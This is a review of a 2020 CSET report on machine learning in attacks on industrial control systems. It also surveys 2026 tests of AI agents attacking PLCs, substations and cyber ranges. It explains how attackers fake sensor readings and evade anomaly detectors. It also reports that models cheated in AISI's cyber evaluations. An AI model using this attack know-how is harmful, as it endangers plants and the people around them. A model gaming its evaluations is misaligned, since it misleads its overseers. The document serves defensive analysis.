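# The 2020 CSET report "Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning"

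## What the report asked, and how attacks on industrial systems work

In most cyberattacks, the attackers steal data, lock it up or erase it. A few attacks have interfered with machinery through the computers that run power grids, refineries and factories. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), by Dakota Cary and Daniel Cebul, examines whether machine learning will make attacks on physical equipment more effective and so more attractive to states. Machine learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published the report in November 2020 as an issue brief, a short paper for policymakers. That month CSET also published a report on automation in hacking more generally, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues' *Automating Cyber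 Attacks* (2020), which had Cary as one of its five authors.

Cary and Cebul reviewed investigators' findings about malware (hostile software) used in past attacks on industrial systems, and academic papers in which researchers used machine learning to attack small test plants. They ran no experiments themselves and called their analysis preliminary because little public research existed. The question had some urgency in 2020. They wrote that Israel had fended off an Iranian attack on a municipal water plant early that year and had responded by attacking the computers of an Iranian port. In 2019, the industrial security company Dragos had added three groups to its list of those targeting industrial systems, bringing the total to eleven.

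"Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning" concluded that machine learning would help the few groups already able to attack industrial systems. Fewer of their attacks would fail, and some would be harder to detect, so states might choose such attacks more often. Weaker groups would gain nothing, because they would still lack the engineering knowledge and the skill to write code for industrial equipment.

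### The parts of an industrial control system

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and instruments that runs a physical process. In a gas pipeline, for example, sensors measure the pressure. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads those measurements and follows instructions programmed by engineers, such as commanding the pumps to push harder if the pressure drops too low. Engineers call pumps and valves actuators because they change something physical. Staff monitor the process and change its settings on an operator screen, called a human-machine interface. A database called the data historian stores past sensor readings and commands, which engineers use to look for faults or savings. Some plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous.

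Together, this hardware and software make up the plant's operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) in its offices. The PLC gets information about the pipe only from sensors, and control room staff get theirs mostly from their screens. Attackers can exploit the reliance on either source.

### From the office network to the plant

Cary and Cebul divide an attack on an industrial control system (ICS) into two stages, following the security researchers Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee. In the first, which begins as an ordinary break-in, the intruders get into the company's office network, often with a deceptive email, then look for a way into the industrial network and collect information about it. In the second, they use that information to develop an attack on that particular plant and deliver it.

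The two stages require different skills. *The Complex World of Offensive ICS Operations*, by Dragos, calls the stages access operations and effects operations, and notes that a team able to manipulate refinery equipment may be unable to break into a network. Separate teams, or even separate governments, may carry out the two stages, over a period of years by Dragos's account. Defenders therefore cannot infer much from a break-in alone. Some intruders only want to keep access to a plant in case of a later conflict.

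Many attackers never go past the office network. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) gives an economic reason: tools for breaking into ordinary Windows computers are widely available, but going further takes time and resources that activist hackers rarely want to commit. Some attackers also have no need to go further, because software that encrypts files for ransom, or wipes them, can halt a company as soon as it is on the office network. Attacks meant to have a precise physical effect do require the extra time and resources.

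### Causing damage, and keeping operators from stopping it

Cary and Cebul distinguish two ways to make a plant damage itself. In direct manipulation, the attacker sends harmful commands to the machinery or rewrites the controller's program. On the pipeline, the attacker would order the pumps to keep running when they should stop. In indirect manipulation, the attacker feeds false data to the controller or to the staff. If a PLC receives falsely low pressure readings, it will follow its normal program and raise the real pressure.

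Operators may notice an attack and intervene, so the attacker must also keep them from seeing what is happening. Shutting down their screens hides the process but alerts them that something is wrong, so the attacker then has to do the damage quickly. Showing them false, normal-looking data gives the attacker more time but is harder, because the false display has to respond believably to their commands.

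Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), explain why hiding an attack is much harder in a plant than in an office. An intruder in an office network can erase the log files, but an attacker in a plant cannot erase physical evidence such as an overflowing tank. The attacker therefore has to start hiding the manipulation before it begins, and hide it everywhere it might show. Their testbed, a small working plant built for research, has two water tanks, and their hypothetical attacker wants to overfill one from the other. Falsifying the level on the local screen is not enough, because another sensor, on the tank that is emptying, reports separately to a remote control centre.

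Malware cannot disable some protections. A mechanical pressure relief valve with no network connection will open when the pressure is high enough, whatever the malware has done to the controllers. Green and colleagues note that the check valves in their test plant, which physically stop water from flowing the wrong way, may force an attacker to choose a different goal. The plant's construction therefore limits the damage, and an attacker who has not studied the mechanical drawings may not know those limits.

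### Why knowing the plant costs so much

Green and colleagues coined the term "process comprehension" for the understanding an attacker needs of the physical and computing parts that together safely deliver a service such as treated water. Cary and Cebul use the term more strictly, to mean a nearly complete understanding of the system. In their example, attackers who want to burst a pipeline must know how much pressure the pipe can bear, which pumps serve that stretch, how to command them, and which safety features could prevent the burst.

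Green and colleagues found that the information an attacker needs is spread across controllers, operator screens, the data historian, network traffic and engineering diagrams. A program copied from a controller may lack the engineers' notes on which line controls which valve, so the attacker has to find that information elsewhere.

What an attacker learns at one site may also be of little use at the next. A company that makes the same product in two factories may have quite different control systems in each, because floor plans, local regulations and equipment makers differ. However, Cary and Cebul note that ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019, so experience with one maker's equipment can partly carry over. Even so, malware written for one plant needs modification before it will work at another.

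*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* reports that past operations required attackers to stay on target for as long as seven months. This figure is the report's own approximation, taken from the time between the first deceptive emails and the blackout in the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, so it covers the break-in as well as the study of the grid. That attack also didn't break machinery on the scale of the cases people fear. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) describes intruders who used fairly simple techniques, tripped the breakers by remote control and left about 230,000 people without power for up to six hours. Seven months is a reasonable figure for a disruption of that sort, but it is weak evidence of how long a precise, destructive attack takes, for which Dragos's "years" may be closer.

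Researchers have also disputed that an attacker needs such full knowledge. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) presents a method that uses an outline of which instruments influence which control decisions to find attacks close to the fastest available. The evidence is a large set of simulated attacks on a model chemical plant. The attacker in that study still has to obtain the outline, and aims to destabilise the process before anyone can react, which is cruder than slow, hidden sabotage. But if the result holds for real plants, the barrier that Cary and Cebul rely on is lower for crude attacks than they suggest.

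### The incidents

The report bases most of its historical argument on four incidents. The best known is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that had sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Observers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has claimed it. It worked by direct manipulation, changing the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal operation. Hemsley and Fisher call it a precision weapon because it searched for an exact combination of software and equipment and shut itself off if it did not find it. Cary and Cebul treat Stuxnet as the model of full process comprehension, the most laborious and most reliable way to prepare an attack. They cite press reports that its makers first tested it on many of the machines involved in enrichment. By some estimates, it damaged up to a fifth of Iran's centrifuges.

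CRASHOVERRIDE, also called Industroyer, worked differently. Russian military hackers used it against the grid in Kyiv in December 2016. Two of its modules relied on information from the previous year's attack. Two others guessed the names of devices on the network until they found real ones, which made up for information the attackers lacked. The attackers still had to place these search modules on the right parts of the network themselves. An attempt to disable the grid's protective equipment failed.

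Cary and Cebul write that the city lost power for several hours in 2016. Spens (2026), in *Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Cyber Targeting in Ukraine*, writes that parts of Kyiv lost power for one hour. Hemsley and Fisher report a much larger outage, affecting 225,000 customers and 30 substations, but their numbers closely match those for 2015 and appear to confuse the two years. The shorter outage better fits the argument that automated searching got the attackers a brief interruption without lasting damage. The attack also fits poorly with the strict definition of process comprehension, because it worked without that comprehension. Cary and Cebul accept this and treat guesswork as a second workable approach that gives the attacker less certainty about the effect.

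The 2017 attack on an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia came closest to endangering lives. The malware, called Triton or Trisis, targeted the plant's safety system. An error in its code sent that system into its fail-safe state, and the plant shut down. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes the shutdown as an accident that led the owner to investigate and find the intruders. In 2022, after the CSET report, US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* dates the intrusion to between May and September 2017 and counts two emergency shutdowns at the refinery, which it does not name. Officials told Fortune (2022) that the refinery did work involving sulfur, which can explode if not properly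 regulated. No court has tested these allegations, but they agree with the CSET report on the main point, that a capable team with months of access foiled its own attack by making a mistake.

Cary and Cebul add, fairly, that without the error the attackers could have caused physical damage, but they leave out a step. According to Chemical Processing, the intruders were trying to change how the safety system would respond to an abnormal situation. If they had succeeded, they would have removed a safeguard, but harm would still have required something else to go wrong, by accident or through a further attack.

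Havex is the weakest of the four. It was a spying tool that gathered information about industrial networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, officers of Russia's security service put malware on more than 17,000 devices in that campaign, partly by hiding Havex in legitimate software updates. Cary and Cebul write that one instance was reportedly detected in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant, which they use to show that even reconnaissance is risky. They cite Hemsley and Fisher, whose history doesn't mention the shutdown and records only that Havex occasionally crashed some common industrial software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), on Havex at an American factory in 2014, likewise relies on crashes that a government team saw in testing, and concludes that the tool was probably not designed to destroy anything. Those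 crashes support the modest claim that scanning a plant can disturb it, but the shutdown needs a better source.

The four cases show that code can break machines and cut power, and that skilled state teams have made serious mistakes. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Hemsley and Fisher warn that most incidents never become public, and the ones that do are a skewed sample. Triton was discovered because it went wrong, while sabotage that passes for ordinary wear may never be counted.

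The choice of cases also matters. Hemsley and Fisher's list includes an attack on a German steel mill, made public in 2014, that would have strengthened the report. Intruders with detailed knowledge of steelmaking kept a blast furnace from shutting down properly and caused massive damage. Two other cases complicate the report because the attackers had nothing like the resources behind Stuxnet. In 2000 one man in Queensland, angry at being refused a job, used a laptop and a radio transmitter to release sewage from a council's pumping stations over three months. In 2016 Verizon reported that activist hackers with ties to Syria had altered the chemicals at a water company, though it judged that they lacked the time and knowledge to do serious harm.

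Cary and Cebul report no use of machine learning in any of the four incidents. The incidents can therefore show only where attackers lost time or made mistakes, and a learned model could not have fixed all of those problems. A model of the plant might have replaced some of Stuxnet's costly rehearsals. It would probably not have saved Triton, which failed because of a programming error in the malware, not a misunderstanding of the refinery.

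## The laboratory studies behind the report, and what it concluded

Cary and Cebul took their evidence about machine learning itself from three academic papers. In all three, the researchers assumed an attacker who was already inside the industrial network and could alter messages between sensors, controllers and machinery. The papers therefore cover only part of the second stage of an attack. Their data also overlap, because each paper uses one or both of two small water testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. One testbed purifies water and the other distributes it.

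### Learning how a plant works from its records

In fuzzing, software testers feed a program large numbers of unexpected inputs until something fails. Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, applied the idea to the pumps and valves of the two testbeds. They wanted realistic attacks that engineers could use to test a plant's defences. Experts can write such attacks by hand, but the work is slow and they have to start again for each new plant.

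Chen and colleagues first trained a model on several days of normal operating data from each plant's historian. Given the current sensor readings and a proposed setting for every pump and valve, the model predicts the next sensor readings. At least 94 percent of its predictions came within 5 percent of the true value. A search program then generated many combinations of settings, used the model to pick the one most likely to push a chosen reading out of its safe range, and applied that combination to the real plant.

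The method ran on the two physical testbeds from the start and drove them into 27 different unsafe states. A state counted as unsafe when a reading left the range set by the manufacturer, so a tank "overflowed" once its level was high enough to risk a spill. Thirteen of the states were abnormal flows of water, six were cuts to a single consumer's supply, four were overflows, three were tanks running too low and one was abnormal pressure. Cary and Cebul wrongly write that the researchers found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow, and then showed that the attacks also worked on the actual testbed. The real result supports their argument better because it covers more kinds of harm.

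The learned model's contribution is less clear. Chen and colleagues also applied random settings without a model, and these reached nine of the 27 states. They tried only ten random combinations, so a longer blind search might have found more. The model and a good search method mattered most for narrow goals. To cut off one consumer without disturbing the others, the program needed a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them over many rounds. Random guesses checked against the model failed every time. This fits the report's view that machine learning will appeal more to attackers who want a specific outcome than to those who want general disruption.

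Five other tank levels moved towards their limits but did not cross them in the 20 minutes allowed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training records held too little information about those conditions. A real attacker could face the same problem, because the attacker wants the plant to do something it rarely or never does, and records of normal operation contain little about that.

When the purification plant's full detection system was running, the program could not reach any unsafe state without setting off an alarm. Two attacks avoided detection only after the researchers switched off one of the system's two kinds of check.

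Cary and Cebul inferred from this study that attackers might spend less time piecing together information from elsewhere, because data from the historian alone had been enough to model the plant. They also inferred that attackers could rehearse on their own computers and discard attacks that would not work. Cary and Cebul admit that the testbed lacked the offline mechanical safeguards that might have prevented damage. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to full-sized plants. Their method was meant for a plant's own engineers, who have the records and know the safe range of each instrument. An outsider would have to steal the records, work out what they refer to, and gain control of the machinery.

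### False readings that stay below the alarm threshold

Many plants use an anomaly detector, software that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. A common type predicts each new reading from earlier ones and raises the alarm if the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. In *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Feng, Li and colleagues tried to produce false readings that would mislead a controller without triggering the alarm.

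The researchers used a generative adversarial network, a technique best known for deepfakes. One neural network, the generator, produces fakes, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real examples. The two are trained against each other until the discriminator can no longer detect the fakes. Here the generator produced sensor readings that differed from the true values by an amount the attacker chose. The discriminator stood in for the plant's anomaly detector, which the attacker could not inspect.

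For the gas pipeline, Feng and colleagues used a public set of about 69,000 records from a laboratory-scale system. The generator had to produce pressure readings four or eight units too low, when pressure normally ranged from 0 to 40. It came within one unit of the target more than 80 percent of the time, and its false readings set off fewer alarms than the genuine ones. That comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because operators had intervened in this pipeline far more often than they would in a working one, which made the genuine pressure hard to predict.

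Feng and colleagues ran their test on recorded data. No controller received the false readings, and they describe an explosion only as a possible consequence. Cary and Cebul incorrectly write that the false readings caused the controller to raise the pressure beyond safe limits.

The water test was a simulation based on the purification plant's records. Feng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to switch on a chemical dosing pump at the wrong time without first raising an alarm. They had added the rule that switched the pump on when a reading became extreme, and they counted the pump's start as a change in water quality without modelling the water itself. Almost every attempt succeeded when they set the alarm never to go off on normal data, but only about 40 percent did when they made it sensitive enough to give a false alarm on one check in a hundred.

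Cary and Cebul acknowledge that the generator may be unable to do harm unnoticed if the alarm is more sensitive or the plant normally runs well within its safe range. But a more sensitive alarm also produces more false alarms. The plant's records contain one reading per second, so a false alarm on one check in a hundred means one roughly every 100 seconds, which no control room would tolerate for long. Feng and colleagues also tested an alarm that adds up small deviations over time. When they set it to allow about one false alarm an hour, 80 to 90 percent of attacks still succeeded. As a defence, they recommend measuring the same process with several sensors and comparing the results.

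The report also notes that this kind of attack affects only the machinery under one controller. Attackers could run several generators at once, but these would have to coordinate, and defenders would notice messages between machines that normally have no reason to communicate. Without coordination, the separate manipulations might produce contradictory readings. One controller may still be enough to cause serious harm, for example if it sets how much chlorine goes into drinking water.

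### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

*Real-time Evasion Attacks with Physical Constraints on Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detectors* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who already controls some pumps and valves and wants to hide what they are doing. The attacker has to evade an anomaly detector that uses a neural network to reconstruct each set of readings. The network learned only from normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, and a large error triggers the alarm.

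Erba and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detector exactly and one who knew only its general type. The second attacker trained another neural network on normal traffic and used it to turn suspicious readings into plausible ones. As a baseline, they also replayed readings recorded on an earlier day. The table gives the share of readings the detector flagged during attacks when the attacker could alter the data from every sensor.

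| Data | No concealment | Old readings replayed | Detector known | Detector unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town water network | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Water distribution testbed | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |

Machine learning was unnecessary for an attacker with complete control of the readings, because replaying old recordings hid the attack at least as well. It became useful when the attacker could alter only some of the readings. On the simulated network, a partial replay contradicted the untouched sensors and raised detection to between 68 and 93 percent, while the learned methods still lowered it. On the testbed, though, an attacker without knowledge of the detector gained little from altering ten or fewer of the 82 readings, and detection stayed between 54 and 68 percent. Altering three better-chosen readings lowered it to 21 percent, but Erba and colleagues had used knowledge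 of the detector to choose them.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on a working testbed and manipulated the plant five times. The detector caught four of the manipulations when they were undisguised and none when the readings were disguised. The researchers simulated the falsification rather than intercepting real traffic. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the method is fast enough to keep up with a running plant.

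Cary and Cebul concluded that attackers could use such methods to camouflage sabotage by ordinary malware. They explain that an attacker can study a detector by feeding it inputs and recording its responses. Erba and colleagues ruled this out for an attacker who did not know the detector, because each probe might set off the alarm. Their attack needs only recordings of normal traffic, so it is more practical than the report implies. It does not reduce the need for process comprehension, however, because the attacker must already know which manipulations will cause damage.

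The paper also supports the report's other point, about flooding operators with false alarms. Erba and colleagues made small changes to normal readings, and the detector raised an alarm on every one. They argue that staff who checked the plant and found nothing wrong would blame the detector, then make it less sensitive or start ignoring it. Cary and Cebul add the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening.

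Nobody tested how operators would react, though. Three Mile Island shows that too many alarms can confuse people during a real emergency, which is different from gradually losing trust in a detector. False alarms could also expose the attackers, as the shutdown did in the Saudi case.

### Who would benefit

Cary and Cebul concluded from these studies that the most advanced groups would gain in three ways. Their attacks would fail less often because they could rehearse on a model. They would prepare faster because they would spend less time interpreting stolen information. And long campaigns that slowly degrade a plant or its products would become easier to hide. The evidence is strongest for concealment, which two papers measured directly. None of the studies measured the other two gains. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with the time a human team would need, and they did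 not rehearse an attack on a model and then carry it out against a defended plant.

The report predicts no gain for weaker groups. They lack the necessary engineering knowledge and coding skill, and they would also have to get the data out of the plant and place their code at the right points in the network. Machine learning is one more skill they would need. Feng and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from their experiment, writing that their technique "significantly lowers the bar" for stealthy attacks. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different obstacles. The experiments suggest that a modest computer and a few days of data can replace some knowledge of the plant, and Chen and colleagues trained their simplest models on a laptop in minutes. But the researchers assumed that attackers already had access and control, so the studies cannot show how hard those are to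 obtain. The report's claim about weaker groups is based on past attacks and the authors' judgement.

Not every capable group would want the technology, either. A model of one plant is useless at another, and some attackers may prefer malware that they can adapt and use quickly against many targets. CRASHOVERRIDE was a step toward such malware. Its effects are less certain, though, and Cary and Cebul think that transferable attacks may only be able to disrupt plants, without destroying anything. Other groups may lack expertise in machine learning, or have political aims that a brief disruption would satisfy.

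The report says that reluctant attackers could be pushed towards machine learning as factories connect more devices to the internet and hand more decisions to software. IBM, for instance, had announced a version of its industrial management software with AI features in 2019. More devices give attackers more ways in, but they also make the system too complicated to understand by hand, so attackers may need a model. This argument leaves out a benefit to defenders, who can use the additional sensors for the cross-checking that Feng and colleagues recommend. The experiments by Erba and colleagues show how falsifying only some of the readings can expose an attack.

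### Would more reliable attacks mean more attacks?

Cary and Cebul say only that fewer failures might lead to more frequent attacks, and they give no evidence about how governments decide. Suppose a government values a successful attack at *B*, thinks it will succeed with probability *p*, and expects harm *C*, which includes retaliation and the loss of its hidden access. Attacking is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. A better model of the plant raises *p*, but this changes the decision only if *p* × *B* was already close to *C*. A more reliable weapon makes little difference to a government that has held back for fear of war.

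A successful attack could also provoke harsher retaliation than a failed one, which would cancel some of the gain. Better concealment has the opposite effect, because a victim who blames worn-out equipment does not retaliate. The report's prediction is therefore most convincing for covert sabotage like Stuxnet, and weaker for open attacks meant to frighten or punish an opponent. Even for covert sabotage, a government that trusts its tools may need fewer attempts to achieve the same result, or may save the tools for a war.

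### The three recommendations

Cary and Cebul's first recommendation is to protect the data historian, because an attacker would use its contents to train a model. Plant operators are responsible for this, but the report recommends that they work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national laboratories on security tools that many plants could use. The advice is sensible but protects only one source of training data. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could collect similar data by monitoring network traffic, as the attackers imagined in the other two papers do.

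The report also recommends that the federal government create a team of specialists to search industrial networks for intruders before any alarm goes off. Existing federal teams responded only after an incident. Attackers have to spend a long time studying a plant, which gives defenders a chance to find them, and the team could use what US intelligence agencies learn about foreign groups' methods. Because plants differ so much, the report suggests organising the specialists by industry and giving them software that maps unfamiliar networks visually. The team could enter a company's network only with the company's consent.

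This proposal is in some tension with the prediction that machine learning will speed up preparation. Cary and Cebul partly resolve the tension by saying that attackers would still need to collect as much information as before, and would save time mainly when interpreting it, which they do on their own computers, where hunters can't see them. But if the historian's data can replace other reconnaissance, intruders could leave sooner and hunters would have less time to find them.

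The last recommendation is to fund research on how attackers might use machine learning, to find weaknesses in their methods. Two national laboratories were already studying the subject from the defenders' side. The work by Chen and colleagues is a good example of the research the report recommends, because their simulated attacker exposed a gap in one part of a respected detection system. The report does not discuss how much of this research should be public, although attackers can read it too. It acknowledges that routine maintenance and software updates often do the most good.

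### The companion report and the way in

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* says little about how attackers enter the office network. Its companion, *Automating Cyber Attacks*, examines each step of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to final goal, and considers what machine learning might add. Buchanan and colleagues expected machine learning to help attackers write deceptive emails, find flaws in software, deliver malicious code and evade defences. They thought it would affect the emails soonest, increasing both their number and their success rate.

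Both reports argued that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning, because ordinary automation already worked well for them and the newer methods were complicated and required suitable data. The reports therefore expected attackers to adopt machine learning only where it offered something that existing tools did not.

They differ on who might benefit. Better deceptive emails, like those that opened the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, could help a group with no engineering knowledge. That group still wouldn't know how to burst a pipeline, but easier entry could let more groups carry out cruder attacks that need little understanding of the industrial process, such as halting a company with ransomware. The claim that weaker attackers gain nothing is therefore true, at most, for precise physical sabotage.

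## Tests of AI agents on industrial systems since the report

Cary and Cebul considered models that an attacker would train on data stolen from one plant. By 2026 researchers were testing a different technology, the language-model agent. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text, including program code and technical documents, and can answer questions or write software on request. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line. It takes a series of actions on a computer towards a goal that a person has set, using the result of each action to choose the next.

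An attacker can use the same agent against any plant and let it work out the details of that plant, without training data or expertise in machine learning. Agents also write code, one of the skills that Cary and Cebul thought weaker groups lacked. Researchers still had to test how much of the engineering knowledge agents could supply.

### From a controller to a lasting physical effect

The most detailed test, *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026), connected four real commercial PLCs from different makers to simulated physical processes. The tanks and heaters existed only in software, so nothing could break. Depending on the process, an agent had to overfill a tank, overheat a heating system, keep a mixing vessel too full and too hot at once, or overfill one of four linked tanks while holding another about half full. The harmful condition had to last for 30 continuous seconds.

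Each of five models tried every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run allowed 100 actions and one hour. A separate program judged the outcome using recorded network traffic and the state of the simulated process, not the agent's own account. The agent held the harmful condition for the required time in 75 runs (31 percent).

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes out of three |
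|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounts for half of the successes, and it typically took about 38 actions when it succeeded. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so some of the lower scores may partly reflect a model's safety training. The scores also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT 5.5.

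Each agent started with a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process, a goal and a limited live view of the process. It had no information about how the PLC communicated, which stored value controlled which pump or heater, or what the PLC's program did. The researchers also gave every agent general advice on how to investigate, which an inexperienced attacker might not think to provide.

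Ninety-eight runs never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. Almost every run got one from two of the PLCs, but four in five failed to on the other two, where only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever succeeded. Zhou and colleagues don't think defenders should rely on this obstacle. When they ran all four processes on a software controller with one common interface, all 60 runs went on to change a value that mattered to the process.

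In a further 62 runs, agents changed such a value on the real PLCs but could not sustain the effect. In 22 of these, the process never stayed abnormal for five seconds. In the other 40 it did, but the agent failed to hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds. The PLC's normal program was still running and counteracted the change, and protective rules took effect when a reading became extreme. For example, overheating the process too far triggered forced cooling. The four linked tanks were the hardest because a change to one disturbed the others. Agents succeeded in 11 of the 33 runs in which they had changed a relevant value on the linked tanks, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

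The agents in these runs lacked process comprehension. An attacker who can send commands but cannot predict the plant's response may cause only a brief disturbance. Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence when they repeated 90 of the runs with a fuller live view of the process. Among agents that had changed a relevant value, the share that went on to succeed rose from 44 to 64 percent. Cary and Cebul had argued that a plant's data would help an attacker in this way, although they meant old records from the historian, not live readings.

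However, all but two of those 62 failures came from the four weaker models. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and succeeded in 38 of them. It failed earlier in eight other runs because it never got a reading. So understanding these particular processes was hardly an obstacle for the best model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers once needed to know about the target in advance, and that capable agents can now learn some of this during the attack.

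That is a fair reading of the results, but the test was easier than attacking a real plant in several respects. The goal specified what counted as harm, which real attackers would have to find out. Zhou and colleagues had also used their own script to check that every goal was achievable, while a real attacker may discover that a relief valve makes the goal impossible. And the agents learned by trial and error with nobody watching, so a wrong guess only slowed them down. In a working plant, the same guesses would move real equipment, and staff might notice.

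PLCBench left out the break-in, the response of human operators, any need to hide the manipulation, plants with several controllers, and damage to equipment. Its protective rules were part of the PLC's own program and reacted mainly to extremes, so they missed some harmful states. Zhou and colleagues recommend that dangerous processes have separate safeguards that an intruder cannot alter through the same controller. Many real plants already have such safeguards, but the agents were not tested against any.

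### Substations, and attacks on the controller itself

An earlier test, *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), gave five models 81 tasks involving electrical substations, where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines on and off. Thirty tasks involved reading a substation's configuration files, and another 30 analysing recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, the agent had to act on a live software imitation of the devices that protect and switch the equipment.

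With only general-purpose tools, GPT-5.1, the best of the five models, scored 96 percent on the files, 85 percent on the recorded traffic and 60 percent on the live tasks. The other four scored between 26 and 48 percent on the live tasks. The models could handle the industry's terminology and could usually navigate a device, but they often tried to change read-only values.

Keppler and colleagues then gave the models tools built for substation communications. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose to 98 percent, and the score of Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, rose from 26 to 82 percent. Weaker groups lack the specialist knowledge to write such tools, but one skilled person can write them once and share them. Needing such tools is therefore a weaker barrier than needing knowledge that an attacker has to gather again at every plant.

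A live task in CritBench counted as complete when a value inside the device changed, for example when a breaker opened. The device was not connected to a simulated grid that could counteract the change. CritBench therefore measures roughly the stage that 137 of the 240 PLCBench runs reached, not the sustained effect that only 75 achieved. That stage is enough for some attacks, such as the one that caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

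The agents in PLCBench used functions that the PLC offers to any computer connected to it. Taking over the PLC's internal software is harder. On 1 September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a study by the security company Forescout in which Anthropic's Claude helped to do this. Forescout was more cautious in the study than the headline suggests. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of PLC and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same maker.

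Claude succeeded, but only after an expert steered it away from dead ends and supplied technical details it had missed. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $536 in usage fees. Claude then produced two working variations in 12 minutes. When the researchers asked it to extend the attack, it wrote to the wrong part of the PLC's memory and permanently disabled the device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without disabling the PLC.

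The study offers limited support for the view that experience with one maker's equipment carries over to that maker's other products. It also shows that an agent's mistakes can have physical effects, such as a dead controller. An attacker who only wanted to stop production might be satisfied with that, but in covert sabotage such a mistake could expose the attack, as one did with Triton. The difficulty of the exercise is not very reassuring because, as Forescout points out, attackers have usually had no need to break a controller's software. They can misuse its legitimate functions, as the agents in PLCBench did.

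### From the office network to the plant

PLCBench, CritBench and the Forescout study all start at the industrial equipment, while AISI's "Cooling Tower" requires the attacker to reach it first. Cooling Tower is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or agents can carry out an attack from beginning to end. It has an ordinary IT part and an industrial part. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The model got stuck in the IT part, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

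In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The same version finished AISI's other range, a purely corporate network, in 6 of 10. AISI thinks both figures would probably rise if the model could run for longer. Its list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 announces no later result for Cooling Tower, so the latest public result is for a model that was several months old by then.

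In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network. An agent also loses nothing by setting off an alarm, whereas real intruders may lose months of work. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it has been developing ranges with active defences. The scores also need care because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The three Cooling Tower completions may still be valid, but a count of finished attempts is weaker evidence than PLCBench's independent record of what the process did.

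Two companies published more dramatic figures in October. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. Agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They reached the control network just over 16 minutes after a breach of the network's outer boundary. That time is not comparable with Cary and Cebul's seven months, which covered a whole operation against a working grid.

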